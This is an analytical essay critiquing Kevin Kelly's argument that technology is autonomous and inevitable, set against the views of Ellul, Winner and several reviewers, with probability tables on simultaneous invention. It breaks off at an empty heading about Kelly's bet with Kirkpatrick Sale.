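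He also reports that engineers cannot find the source of a few per cent of the errors in network traffic, and concludes that "the technium is whispering to itself". But an unexplained error shows only that nobody has found its cause, and both heat and cosmic rays can alter a bit in a machine. His remaining sign is that traffic now has a fractal pattern, in which a short stretch resembles a long one, but coastlines have such patterns too. Kelly concedes that this does not prove autonomy. He adds that autonomy is often self-evident long before anyone can prove it, which gives readers who don't find it evident no reason to accept it.

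### What "want" means

Kelly uses "want" to mean a tendency, and he does not believe the technium is conscious. He thinks it drifts in certain directions much as bacteria drift towards food without knowing that they need it. *What Technology Wants* (Kelly and Myers, 2010), the transcript of a talk Kelly gave on the day the book came out, compares the technium to a plant that leans towards the light.

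His most vivid example is PR2, a wheeled robot built by the Californian company Willow Garage. Its programmers designed it to look for power when its battery ran low, and it found its own way to one of a dozen sockets and plugged itself in. Before they perfected the software, one robot kept plugging itself in with a full battery, and another drove off trailing its cord. Kelly says a person who stands between the robot and its socket can feel what it wants.

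Plants lean towards the light because plants that did so left more offspring, and the robot has its goal because programmers gave it one. But there is only one technium, so its tendencies did not come from selection among competing techniums. They come from the millions of people and firms inside it who copy what works. "Want" is then a short name for the total effect, as when somebody says that water wants to run downhill. That is harmless as description, but Kelly also advises people to align themselves with what technology wants. A strong tendency is not necessarily a good one, and people may have reason to resist it, as they do when they pump water out of cellars.

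In the talk, Kelly and Myers say that technology becomes more complicated, diverse, specialised and widespread, that more energy passes through each gram of it, and that it gives people more choices. Kelly traces these trends back through living things to the stars. Gram for gram, more energy flows through a sunflower than through the sun, and more still through a jet engine or a computer chip.

Such trends, like Ellul's efficiency, depend on what someone chooses to measure. Farming equipment has become more diverse, but crops have become less diverse because farmers in many countries have replaced thousands of local varieties of rice and wheat with a few that yield more.

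### The same invention, several times

The best argument in the book, which does not depend on technology having wants, is based on how often several people make the same discovery at about the same time. Ellul and Heilbroner had both noticed this, and Kelly collects many more cases. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both applied to patent the telephone on 14 February 1876. Four observers discovered sunspots in 1611. Historians have named 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison. When the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,718 American scientists in 1974, 46 per cent believed that somebody had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16 per cent said three times or more.

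The wartime race for atomic energy gave Kelly something close to an experiment. Seven teams worked in secret from one another, and six of them derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. The seventh, in Japan, came close. Kelly concludes that the formula was inevitable at that time. He says that if one inventor does not make the next step, another will.

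As in Ellul's example of atomic research, the teams started from the same knowledge, because all of them had read the papers on nuclear fission that physicists published in 1939. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who both arrived at the theory of natural selection, had read Thomas Malthus's book on population. People who start from the same knowledge will often take the same next step. Kelly would agree, and he claims only that the step comes once the knowledge exists. It still might not come if hardly anybody is looking for it.

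Kelly also relies on the psychologist Dean Simonton, who compiled 1,546 cases of simultaneous invention and counted how many people had made each one. The counts formed a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by rare chance events that have many opportunities to occur. Kelly takes this to mean that inventors are nearly interchangeable and their inventions inevitable. Simonton himself thought the pattern favoured chance over the idea that a discovery becomes unavoidable when the time is ripe.

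### The apples that nobody picks

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, had worked through that arithmetic in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching up for one. There is one man per apple on average, but in some cases several men grab the same apple, and other apples go untouched.

If μ is the average number of attempts per discovery, the share of discoveries that receive exactly *k* attempts is μ^k × e^(−μ) / *k*!, where e is about 2.718. Each row of this table gives the result for a different average:

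| Average attempts per ripe discovery | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Two or more people make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 91% |

Price modeled simultaneous discovery as people picking apples at random, with an average of one picker per apple. For a thousand apples, the model gives 184 picked by two people, 61 by three and 15 by four. These numbers fit well with Merton's list of 264 simultaneous discoveries, which contains 179 pairs, 51 triples and 17 quadruples.

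It also counts against strict inevitability. When there is one attempt per discovery on average, people make 63 per cent of the ripe discoveries, and about four in ten of those have more than one discoverer. A historian who studied them would find many duplicates and might well conclude that every discovery was bound to be made, because he would have no record of the 37 per cent that everybody missed. If ripe discoveries were almost certain to be made, nearly all of them would have more than one discoverer, as in the bottom row.

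Kelly answers that historians undercount duplicates. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard wrote that he dropped a line of work when he saw others following it, and many scientists must have done the same, so the true average is probably higher than the lists suggest. But Kelly also asked Nathan Myhrvold, whose company Intellectual Ventures holds meetings to come up with patentable ideas, how many of its inventions other people had also thought of. Myhrvold said about 20 per cent, that he knew of. Even if the real figure were twice as high, most of the inventions would have no duplicates.

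A missed discovery can usually still be made later, however. If researchers make further rounds of attempts, with the same average of one attempt per discovery, 14 per cent of discoveries will remain unmade after two rounds, 5 per cent after three, and less than 1 per cent after five. This supports Kelly in the long run, as long as people keep looking, but the delay can be long. Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's work on heredity for 35 years before three of them rediscovered it.

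People also influence the average number of attempts per discovery, which depends on how many of them know enough to try and on who pays them. A government that halved this average in a field from two to one would, without banning anything, raise the share of discoveries that everybody missed from 14 to 37 per cent.

The same calculation applies to an illustration Kelly takes from the inventor Danny Hillis. About 10,000 people think of using electricity for lighting. One in ten of them imagines how, one in ten of those works out the details, one in ten of those builds a working bulb, and one in ten of those persuades the world to use it. Kelly says that any reasonable person would put the chance of somebody succeeding at 100 per cent. On these numbers, each person has one chance in 10,000, so the expected number of successes is one, as on Price's tree, and the chance that nobody succeeds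 is 37 per cent.

Kelly may still be right that the light bulb was inevitable. Inventors were competing to get the world to adopt a bulb, and if Edison had dropped out, Joseph Swan, who had a working bulb in England, could have won instead. When ten working devices are expected, the chance of getting none is about one in 22,000. Inventions that many people want and several can build are therefore close to inevitable, but this argument does not cover every possible invention.

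It is also hard to decide when two inventions are the same. Kelly points out that other writers had published stories about boy wizards before Harry Potter, one with a pet owl and another with a gateway on a railway platform, and he calls such a story inevitable at that point in Western culture. But a looser description of an invention lets more people count as its inventors. Kelly accepts this and limits inevitability to the general idea, leaving the details to the inventor. The atomic teams wrote their formula in different ways, and four of them mostly ignored it as theory. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of these built the bomb.

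Kelly's evidence from prehistory is the order in which inventions appeared. He compared 53 inventions that people had made separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia, and found that the three sequences matched with a coefficient of 0.93. He says that anything above 0.5 is better than random, but if this is an ordinary correlation, unrelated sequences would score about zero, so the match is even better than he suggests. Because the list includes only things that people invented in all three places, it cannot show how often a society went without an invention. People in ancient Mexico, for example, put wheels on small clay animals but had no carts, probably because they had no large animals to pull them.

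### Inevitable stages and chosen forms

Kelly describes three influences on technology. Physics and the internal tendencies of complex systems impose certain stages, earlier inventions limit later ones, and people choose among the options that remain. Kelly says telephones were inevitable but the iPhone was not. He compares this to growing up, where nobody chooses whether to become a teenager, but genes and upbringing do not settle what kind of person the teenager becomes.

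Kelly distinguishes two senses of "inevitable". In the weak one, somebody will eventually build a prototype of anything that can be built, including jetpacks and cats that glow in the dark. In the strong one, people adopt the technology so widely that individual choices cannot stop it. His test case is the picture phone. An artist sketched one in 1878, the German post office demonstrated some in 1938, and AT&T sold a service after 1964 that never had more than about 500 subscribers. In 2010 Kelly could video call his daughter in Shanghai for free but seldom did. He thought the case supported both sides of the argument over inevitability. Ten years later, when the pandemic closed workplaces, video calls became routine. This fits his view that such things arrive eventually, though it took cheap networks, cameras in every laptop and an emergency.

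Kelly weakens the idea further with a comparison he borrows from the writer Robert Wright. A poppy seed's destiny is to become a poppy, though many seeds end up on bagels. By "inevitable" Kelly means the direction in which something tends to develop, so an inevitable technology may never appear. This idea is reasonable, but much weaker than the word "inevitable" suggests.

Kelly illustrates how the past limits the present with the old story that railway tracks are 4 feet 8½ inches apart because the wheels of Roman chariots were. He calls the story basically true. Historians doubt the Roman part, and people have changed the width of railways when they had reason to. Much of the American South used a wider track until 1886, when the railway companies agreed on a date and moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of line in about two days.

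To illustrate choice, Kelly uses a satellite photograph of East Asia at night, in which North Korea is a dark patch between brightly lit neighbours, even though the technology to light it was available next door. He takes this as evidence that governments decide how a society uses an inevitable technology. The photograph also shows that a government can keep most of its people from using one at all, which does them terrible harm.

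### Steady curves

Kelly believes technology largely determines the pace of inventions as well as their order. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of the chip company Intel, plotted five data points and predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate, which it did for decades. Moore and the engineer Carver Mead thought people had made the prediction come true, because each firm expected its rivals to keep to the schedule and invested accordingly.

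Kelly replies that belief cannot be the whole explanation, since steelmakers would also have liked such a curve and never got one. The trend also began before anybody noticed it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil traced the falling cost of calculation back to about 1900, through mechanical calculators, relays and vacuum tubes. Kelly's own explanation is that chips, disks and optical fibres work better as their parts get smaller, whereas aircraft and skyscrapers need more energy as they grow. This is the most convincing part of his case that some technologies develop along a path that nobody designed.

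His other curves have done less well. In 1953 the American air force plotted speed records and found that the line pointed to satellites within four years and to the Moon soon afterwards. Both predictions came true, and Kelly counts this as a triumph for reading curves. But the same chart extends to interstellar spacecraft, and for more than fifty years after 1969 no crew travelled faster than the astronauts of Apollo 10, because governments had stopped paying for greater speed. Kelly also expected the cost of solar power to fall only in a straight line. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the next ten years, after German subsidies created a large market and Chinese factories expanded to supply it.

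Kelly accepts that people can change how fast chips improve. If the Soviet Union had won the cold war, he guesses, chips would still have improved, perhaps doubling in power every five years. He treats this difference as minor. By his own figure, chips became about 30 million times more powerful in fifty years, which is a doubling every two years (2²⁵ is 33.5 million). Doubling every five years would have made them only about a thousand times more powerful (2¹⁰), so the world of 2015 would have been using the chips of 1985. That thirty-year delay would matter to anyone who wanted more time to prepare for a technology.

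### Kaczynski's premise without his conclusion

Kelly next asks whether all this is good for people, and he starts with Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs that he posted or planted between 1978 and 1995. Newspapers published Kaczynski's manifesto against industrial society, as he wanted. Kelly calls his chapter "The Unabomber Was Right", after the name investigators gave the bomber. Friends advised Kelly not to mention Kaczynski, but he quotes the manifesto at length because he thinks it states the case that technology is autonomous, often better than he can, and because it shows that people who hate the technium see the same thing in it as he does.

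Kelly accepts several of Kaczynski's premises. He agrees that technology forms one system, so nobody can keep the good parts and throw away the bad, as Ellul had also argued. He also agrees that the system resists attempts to shrink it, and that a device people are free to ignore at first may become one they cannot live without. For example, cars draw money away from buses, the buses get worse, and more people have to buy a car.

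Kelly rejects the conclusion that technology destroys freedom and that people should therefore wreck the industrial system. He says that some of Kaczynski's observations are true but that this does not absolve him of murder. His main argument is that Kaczynski confused latitude with freedom. In his Montana cabin Kaczynski could hoe his potatoes whenever he liked, but there was little else he could do. Billions of people have left homes much like that cabin for cities, knowing what they give up. The cabin was also full of shop-bought goods. The collapse of industry would starve most living people, as Kaczynski admitted. Kelly had already bet the anti-technology writer Kirkpatrick Sale $1,000 in 1995 that civilisation would not collapse by 2020.

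The migrants are good evidence that cities offer things villagers want, but weaker evidence about technology as a whole, because a migrant chooses between a village and a city as they stand and has no say in how either develops. Every Skolt family had a reason to buy a snowmobile, but together they lost their herds. *What Tech Wants*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that Kelly does not consider coordination failures like this.

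### Slightly more good than harm

Kelly counts road deaths, extinctions, poisoned lakes and dull jobs among technology's harms, and thinks most of the world's new problems come from earlier technology. But in his view, people weigh the harms against the benefits, mostly without putting either into words, and keep choosing technology because they find the benefit greater, "but not by much".

Kelly thinks a small margin of benefits over harms is enough because he expects it to compound. Something that grows by 1 per cent a year is 2.7 times as large after a century. He does not measure the margin, though, and if harms exceeded benefits by 1 per cent, they would compound as well.

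Kelly also argues that choice is good in itself. He imagines a treatment that makes 100 people immortal and kills one. Even if the gains and losses cancelled out, he says, having the option would make the world better. But the person who dies may not have chosen the treatment. Extra options can also leave everyone worse off, as when two neighbouring countries both acquire a weapon and each feels less safe.

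In the talk, Kelly and Myers argue that because choice is valuable, we have an obligation to increase the amount of technology in the world. If Mozart had been born before the piano and the symphony, nobody would have heard what he could do, and some children alive today may need instruments that do not exist yet. This is an attractive reason to invent things, and a better reason to give poor children the schools and clean water that already exist, which Kelly also recommends. However, the argument provides no way to decide which inventions to leave alone.

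### Bans that end, and bans that do not

Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the last thousand years, counting only official ones by a nation, a culture or a religious group, and found about 40. By his reckoning, the shoguns' restrictions on guns in Japan and the Ming dynasty's on exploration ships in China each lasted about three centuries. The scribes of Paris kept printing out for only 20 years. In 1139 a church council banned the crossbow, but armies went on using it. Kelly plotted how long each ban lasted against the year it began and found that bans have become shorter. He concludes that bans only postpone a technology.

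The chart includes only bans that have ended, which by itself produces much of this result. In a book published in 2010, a completed ban from 1900 could have lasted at most 110 years, and one from 1990 at most 20, so the durations would shrink towards the right-hand edge even if modern bans were as durable as medieval ones. The chart leaves out the most successful bans because they are still in force.

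Elsewhere in the book, Kelly mentions one of these, the regulation of lead in petrol, which he praises as reasonable because it followed a scientific consensus. Governments went on to ban leaded petrol for cars almost everywhere, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. A good substitute made this easier, as it did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The count of only 40 bans in a thousand years is also weak evidence that bans fail, because it mostly shows that societies seldom try them.

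Kelly's best point is that a technology forbidden in one place tends to carry on elsewhere. Florence stopped its bankers from using Arabic numerals in 1299, while the rest of Italy adopted them. He predicted that genetically modified crops would also spread everywhere and that people would have no choice about them. More than a decade later, only Spain and Portugal grew them commercially in the European Union, although farmers in the Americas grew them on a vast scale. A ban can therefore last in one region without stopping the technology elsewhere.

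Even postponing a technology is a way to steer it, and people may know more about it by the time it arrives. Kelly notes that some groups find delay useful, and the group he admires most has practised it for a century.

### How the Amish decide

The Amish are a Protestant community in North America whose members mostly farm or run small workshops. Kelly visited them several times and found them much less hostile to machines than their reputation suggests. In one furniture workshop in Pennsylvania, men used power saws and sanders that ran on compressed air from a diesel engine, so the owner did not need grid electricity. In a workshop run by strict Mennonites, a related group, a fourteen-year-old girl in a bonnet and long dress operated a $400,000 computer-controlled milling machine.

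An Amish man who wants to try a new device asks his bishop, who may agree on condition that he gives it up if it harms him or others. The neighbours then watch how it affects his family and everybody else. When cars appeared, the Amish noticed that drivers went sightseeing on Sundays instead of visiting relatives and the sick. The stricter churches let members ride in cars but not own them. Bishops in some places forbade credit cards after a trial, because farmers had run up debts that their relatives had to help pay.

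This is close to what Winner wanted. The Amish agree beforehand that a technology should strengthen family and community. They try it, observe the results, and keep the power to withdraw it. Kelly estimates that they adopt technologies about fifty years after other Americans, when a device is cheap and its faults are well known. By his standards, they are more scientific about technology than most consumers, who accept it on faith.

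Kelly doubts that a large and varied society could copy the Amish, because modern people are good at trying things and bad at giving them up. The Amish method relies on a shared religion and on pressure that he describes as bordering on coercion. Amish children leave school after eighth grade, at about fourteen, and girls can expect to be housewives. The community buys its metal, fuel and solar panels from outside and sends its sick to outside doctors. It does not have to keep up with any military rival, because the United States defends it. With that protection, refusing technology has not weakened the Amish. Their numbers grow by 4 per cent a year, according to Kelly, and at that rate would double in about 18 years.

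The Amish also complicate Kelly's survey of bans. Their refusal to own cars fits his definition of a large-scale prohibition and has lasted a hundred years, but his chart leaves it out because it has not ended.

Kelly has no smartphone, television or laptop, and says he keeps technology at arm's length. But he does not recommend the Amish way for everyone. Somebody has to invent many tools before a person can select a few, so he wants people to keep the technology in their own lives to a minimum and to increase the amount in the world. He does not explain how people can keep to that minimum as the amount grows, although he had agreed with Kaczynski that optional technologies tend to become compulsory.

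### Trying a technology and correcting it

For everybody else, Kelly recommends the proactionary principle, which the philosopher Max More proposed in 2004 against the precautionary principle. Under the strict form of the precautionary principle, people should not adopt a technology until its promoters have shown it to be safe. Kelly objects that nobody can show this, because a technology's important effects appear only when many people use it. Edison could not say what his phonograph was for, and he put recorded music last on his list of possible uses. Watching a few early motorists could not have shown what traffic jams and suburbs would be like. Caution also harms people, such as those who die of a disease while regulators delay a treatment.

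More had ten guidelines, and Kelly reduces them to five:

- Anticipate as many harms and benefits as possible, without expecting the forecast to be right.
- Keep testing the technology for as long as people use it.
- Give known risks priority over imagined ones, and judge natural risks by the same standard as technological ones.
- Repair harm quickly and compensate the victims for actual damage.
- Find a better use for a troublesome technology instead of banning it.

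Most of this is sensible, and the demand for lifelong testing improves on a single inspection before sale. The weak point is the reliance on repairing harm. Kelly's model is the software industry, which expects bugs and fixes them, but damage to a child's limbs cannot be fixed like a bug. In the late 1950s and early 1960s the sedative thalidomide injured more than 10,000 babies, most of them in countries that had let it onto the market. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. Kelly cites thalidomide as an example of a good idea that went wrong, but not as a case where caution worked.

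Kelly sees a related problem in technologies that copy themselves, such as modified organisms and computer viruses, because the copies can't easily be called back. His advice is still to embrace them early and train them, as parents train a difficult child. Early engagement teaches people more than standing back would, but the principle depends on being able to correct mistakes, and by his own account that is hardest with these technologies. They are therefore where one would most want a pause before release.

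The contrast between banning and redirecting is also less sharp than he makes it. His example is DDT, which he calls a disaster when farmers sprayed it on cotton and a public-health hero when people spray it inside houses against malaria. He says countries agreed by international treaty to phase it out altogether. But the treaty they signed at Stockholm in 2001 redirected DDT to disease control, the use Kelly wanted, by prohibiting its other uses.

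### *The Inevitable*

In *The Inevitable* (2016), Kelly applied the same view to digital technology over the following thirty years. He described twelve trends, such as sharing, filtering and tracking, and named them with verbs because he thought the processes would outlast any product. Computers work by copying, so he thought it was futile for record companies to fight copying. They did better when they sold access to music and stopped trying to protect each copy. He also distinguished a trend from the form it takes more plainly than before. He thought a worldwide network was bound to come, but that people could have made it national, commercial or secret.

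Kelly recommended what he called vigilant acceptance, using a new technology to learn how to civilise it. For example, he expected devices to record more and more of what people do, and he did not think anyone could prevent this, but people could decide who would see the records. He preferred that those who are watched be able to find out who is watching and watch them in return.

A later example shows how much such choices of form can matter. In 2021 Apple, which sells advertising itself, changed the iPhone's software so that apps had to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Many users refused. Early in 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, expected the change to cost it about $10 billion that year. Phones still record a great deal, as Kelly predicted, but changing one default disrupted a large part of the trade in those records.

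## One premise, opposite verdicts: where Ellul and Winner part from Kelly

Doug Hill, a writer on the philosophy of technology, says in Cyborgology's *The Unabomber's Favorite Philosopher (and Mine)* (2012) that Kelly often cites Winner in *What Technology Wants* and credits *Autonomous Technology* as a key influence, but never mentions Ellul. Hill still finds Ellul's thought in the book. He quotes Kelly's statement that the technium "transcends human actions and desires" and remarks that it could hardly be more Ellulian. Hill thinks the main difference between Kelly and Ellul is that Kelly expects technology to increase human freedom in the end, while Ellul expected the opposite.

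That is a fair summary of the quarrel, but it makes the three authors' descriptions of technology sound more alike than they are.

| | Ellul | Winner | Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system is | Technique: all methods aimed at efficiency, forming one whole | Particular large systems, and the habits people form around them | The technium: all tools, ideas and institutions |
| How far it is autonomous | Almost completely | It varies from system to system | Partly: the stages are inevitable, but people choose the forms |
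| What drives it | Comparison by efficiency, and techniques that combine | Separate decisions, technical requirements, and managers who protect their systems | Physics, earlier inventions, and people who copy what works |
| What happens to human ends | Technique replaces them | People adjust them to the available means | People gain more ends to choose from |
| What counts as good | Freedom from necessity | A say in the conditions one lives under | More options |
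| What people should do | Wake up to the necessity; he offers no programme | Debate designs early, and take systems apart to learn from them | Adopt early, keep testing, redirect what does harm |

### How much they agree on

All three believe that technologies depend on one another so closely that nobody can understand them one at a time, that nobody planned the result, and that most people had failed to notice. Winner wrote that techniques had become so much a part of everyday life that they were virtually invisible. Kelly says much the same, and adds that the word "technology" did not occur twice in a State of the Union address until 1952.

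They also agree that people are part of the system. Many philosophers dismiss Ellul because he seems to say that technology has a life of its own. Hill answers that technique, as Ellul defines it, includes human beings and would collapse without their assent.

Ellul, Winner and Kelly agree less about what people can do. Suppose a government wanted to stop a technology that its engineers knew how to build. Ellul, in 1954, would have said this was impossible. Kelly would say the government could stop the technology for a while within its borders, and could greatly influence its form. Winner would say the government could stop it if it understood the technology and was willing to go without the benefits, though he thought governments rarely tried. Kelly is therefore closer to Ellul on whether a technology will arrive, and closer to Winner on what form it will take.

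Winner also doubts the inevitability that Kelly asserts. He wrote in 1977 that people had accepted the disruptions of technology as inevitable simply because nobody had bothered to ask about other possibilities. He thus attributes their acceptance to a habit of thought, which people can change. Hill quotes Winner's description of Ellul's *The Technological Society* as "a wholesale catalog of assertions and illustrations buzzing around a particular point". Winner still thought one could learn from Ellul's vision without adopting the oddities of his work.

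Hill himself defends a fourth version, which he calls "de facto" autonomy. In another Cyborgology essay he argues that people could in theory detach themselves from the systems they depend on, but that in practice the disruption would be unbearable. His example is Japan, where opponents of nuclear power had hoped that the shutdowns after the 2011 disaster would become permanent, but by the time he wrote, observers expected most of the reactors to reopen.

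They were wrong about that, at least for a long time. Ten years after the accident, Japan had restarted only nine of its 54 reactors, and for almost two of those years it ran none. It burned more imported gas and coal and used less electricity. The Japanese could not do without power stations, which supports Hill, but they did without most of their reactors for a decade. Anyone who claims that people cannot leave a system therefore has to specify which system, since dependence on electricity is much harder to escape than dependence on reactors.

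### New options and the wants that value them

Kelly describes in his first chapter how he changed his mind about technology. As a boy in New Jersey he thought television and the car were "bossy", because they seemed to get people to serve them and to buy still more technologies, such as freeways, drive-in theatres and fast food. Winner would have recognised this as the technological imperative. Around 1980 Kelly joined an experimental conferencing system for computer users, where he watched strangers meet, collaborate and write a great deal. He decided that technology had the power to "satisfy (and create) desires" but also "brought new opportunities", and he came to see such opportunities in cars, chain saws and even television.

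An extra option is a gain only if somebody values it, and what people value depends on what they want. Kelly relies on the wants people have once a technology is there, since they keep buying it and seldom go back to living without it. Ellul and Winner ask where those wants came from. If the technology helped to produce them, people's satisfaction is weaker evidence of its benefit than it looks, much as a school's good results prove little if the school sets and marks its own exams.

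A woman walks to a village shop where she knows everybody. Cars arrive, and she can now also reach a supermarket, a cinema and a better job in the next town, so she has four options instead of one. A few years later the village shop closes for lack of customers, leaving three, all of which require a car. Before the change, she would have said that she wanted company and bread within walking distance, and by that standard she is worse off. Ten years later she wants low prices, variety and her job, and would hate to lose the car. She is sincere both times, and the increase from one option to three does not settle which set of wants should decide whether she is better off.

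Kelly has a good reply. Every want comes from somewhere. The village formed her liking for the village shop, and Ellul himself denied that people in earlier societies were free. A want is not false merely because a machine helped form it. Many technologies also serve wants much older than they are, as aspirin serves the wish for relief from headaches. Kelly lists aspirin, cotton clothing, metal pots and telephones, which people almost everywhere take when they can get them.

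The most useful witnesses are people who have lived both ways and can still go back. Many of the migrants Kelly describes, who left villages for cities, come close to meeting that description. The herders of Sevettijärvi do not, because after a few years a family could no longer gather its reindeer on skis even if it wanted to.

Ellul's position is harder to test than Winner's, because if technique has shaped every want, it has also shaped those of its critics, and no one has an independent basis for saying that things have gone wrong. Winner needs only the weaker claim that people should examine their wants before a system makes one answer compulsory. He wrote that technology deals with "establishing what one wants" as well as how to pursue it. He mocked scholars who listed the effects of a device and then left "poor mankind" to decide between good and evil.

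### The telephone

The early history of the telephone mostly favours Kelly, because people used it for their own purposes and the companies adapted to them. In 1920 about 39 per cent of American farms had a telephone, slightly more than the share of all households, and many farmers had put up the lines themselves. The sociologist Claude Fischer describes in *America Calling* (1992) how the telephone companies long saw it as a tool for business and errands, and frowned on chatting. Subscribers, especially women, kept calling their friends, and in the 1920s the companies began to advertise the telephone for conversation.

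Farmers could also give up the telephone. When farm incomes collapsed, so did the number of subscribers, and by 1940 only a quarter of farms had a telephone. A farmer who dropped it lost something useful, but he could still sell his crops and see his neighbours.

Giving up a telephone is much harder now than it was in 1999. The United States had about two million payphones that year and about a hundred thousand in 2018, so someone without a telephone can usually no longer make a call from the street. Banks send codes to mobile phones, and some car parks take payment only through an app. Kelly would point out that people can do far more with a telephone than they once could, but he doesn't count the things they can no longer do without one.

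People's wants have changed as well. Once most people carried a phone, they began to expect an excuse for an unanswered call, and many employers came to expect replies in the evening. Few people had asked for this. Winner would call it reverse adaptation, because the wish to reach someone at any hour grew out of the ability to do so.

People can still argue about constant availability. Since 2017, French companies with at least fifty employees have had to negotiate rules on when staff may ignore work messages. The law doesn't take away any device or option, and it is fairly weak, because a company that fails to reach an agreement can write its own rules. Even so, French legislators treated constant availability as something a society may have an opinion on, and Ellul's 1954 account left little room for that.

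The two tests give different results for the same invention at different dates. Counting options worked well while people who refused the telephone could live much as before, but it became misleading once other people's telephones had changed the refusers' lives too.

### Winner on *Wired* and its politics

Winner had encountered the optimistic view of autonomous technology before Kelly wrote his book about it, and in 1977 he described the hope behind it as a voluntary determinism. The new magazines and manifestos of the 1990s gave him a more specific target. In *Peter Pan in Cyberspace*, Winner (1995) criticized the political vision of *Wired*, where Kelly was then executive editor.

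Other critics had similar suspicions. *What does technology want?* (Sirius, 1998), an interview with Kelly for the online magazine *Salon*, recalls that they connected *Out of Control* with the libertarian tendencies of *Wired* and read it as a defence of mercilessly Darwinian free enterprise. Kelly, who was promoting a book of business advice, explained in the interview why managing technology is like raising children. The interview's title linked him to the question he later made famous, twelve years before he published *What Technology Wants*.

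Winner's fullest criticism was an essay on what he called cyberlibertarianism, and Fernhout (2010) copied long passages of it in *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism*. Winner used the word for a mixture of radical individualism, free-market economics, contempt for government and excitement about computers. He thought its supporters showed little concern for who would gain, who would lose, and who would get to decide.

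Winner's main example was the "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age", a manifesto sponsored by a foundation close to the Republican politician Newt Gingrich. The manifesto declares that the people, not the government, own cyberspace. Winner shows that this meant private ownership by large communications companies, rather than a commons in which everybody has rights and duties. The manifesto praises competition but opposes rules that would force cable and telephone companies to compete with each other, on the grounds that such rules would slow the building of a great interactive network.

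Winner pointed out that enthusiasts had predicted electronic media would break up large, centralised organisations, but Disney had just merged with the television network ABC, and Time Warner with Turner Broadcasting. He worried about what would happen to a democracy if a few companies controlled the main channels for news, entertainment and opinion. The internet did let millions of people publish, as Kelly had foreseen, but a handful of companies now decide much of what those people see, which supports Winner's argument.

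Kelly did not write the manifesto, however, and Winner's criticism applies to him only in part. In his later books he treats the ownership of a network as a matter of choice, so he could accept most of what Winner says about mergers. He says less about who makes that choice, which was Winner's central question. Someone who thinks a worldwide network was inevitable, and is delighted by it, has less reason to ask which companies lobbied for its rules.

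Winner responded to the cyberlibertarians with a proposal to treat each new use of a computer as a seed, not with an opposite ideology. A use that seems harmless becomes a practice, practices create relationships, and relationships become institutions, which then provide the framework of everyone's life. Work messages sent in the evening have followed this course. Winner wanted people to ask at the start whether they wished to foster the resulting practices and institutions, or to change or oppose them. The difficulty, which he had described himself, is that nobody can tell in advance which seeds will grow, so a society would have to examine every one, and that would leave time for little else.

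A decade later, Winner (2005) returned to the subject in *Technological Euphoria and Contemporary Citizenship*. He blamed a euphoria about technology as old as the American republic for the lack of serious thought about whether a new device would be good for political freedom.

### Kelly's reviewers

The historian David Nye began his 2011 *American Scientist* review of *What Technology Wants* with the title. He thought nearly all historians of technology would reply that technology has no wants, and that a tool is inert until people decide whether and how to use it. This reply refutes the metaphor, but it comes close to the instrumentalism that Ellul, Winner and Kelly all reject for good reasons, since even an inert motorway makes it hard to walk to the shops.

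Nye is more effective on the details. Kelly says technology tends towards thirteen things, including efficiency, complexity, specialisation, freedom and beauty. Nye questions whether more complexity produces efficiency, and whether more structure and specialisation bring freedom. He finds the list arbitrary, since one could argue just as plausibly that technology wants to dominate or eliminate human beings, and he asks why we should assume it is benign.

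Kelly says that humanity has reached a tipping point, where the technium can alter people more than people can alter it. Nye's best question is why anyone should expect choices to expand if the machinery is taking over.

The two claims are compatible, though this doesn't help Kelly much. A customer in a large supermarket has far more to choose from than a villager who grows her own food, but the villager decides what to plant, while the customer has no say in what the shop stocks. Choices can multiply while fewer people have any influence over what is offered. Kelly welcomes the additional choices, but Winner thinks citizens should also help decide what is offered, and he would see the tipping point as a defeat even if people had plenty to choose from.

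Nye also considers the idea of inevitable progress dangerous, because anyone who believes it will see little point in regulation. Kelly does not draw that conclusion, since he wants lifelong testing. But an official who remembers only the word "inevitable", which Kelly later used in a book title, may reach it.

David Banks objects to how Kelly adds up gains and losses. In The Society Pages' *A Review of Kevin Kelly's What Technology Wants*, he recalls that Charles Dickens attacked the statisticians of his day for inventing the "average man", whose rising wages allowed politicians to ignore the poor. Banks thinks Kelly's global averages have the same effect. He argues that the "we" who live better include the designer in Palo Alto, while the Chinese workers who assemble iPads deal with the unpleasant part.

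A technology can produce a net gain while leaving some people much worse off. Suppose a device makes ninety people $200 a year better off and ten people $1,000 worse off. The gains come to $18,000 and the losses to $10,000, so the average person gains $80 even though one in ten is badly hurt. The winners could repay the losers in full and still be $8,000 ahead. Kelly's version of the proactionary principle does include compensation for actual damage, but someone must first establish the damage. Banks points out that poor communities often have no control over the environmental dangers near their homes, or do not know about them. If regulators had waited for irrefutable proof of harm, he says, lead paint and asbestos would have stayed on the market.

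He is less fair when he says that Kelly's one clear suggestion is to leave technology alone. Austin, a reader of the review, rightly replied that Kelly admires how the Amish decide which technologies to adopt.

Banks also quotes the critic Evgeny Morozov, who could not imagine Ellul advising Danone or Halliburton as the technology gurus of Kelly's generation do. Kelly's clients do not make his arguments wrong, but they may help explain why he counts some things and not others. The arguments about averages and refusal do not depend on who his clients are.

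### The bet with Kirkpatrick Sale

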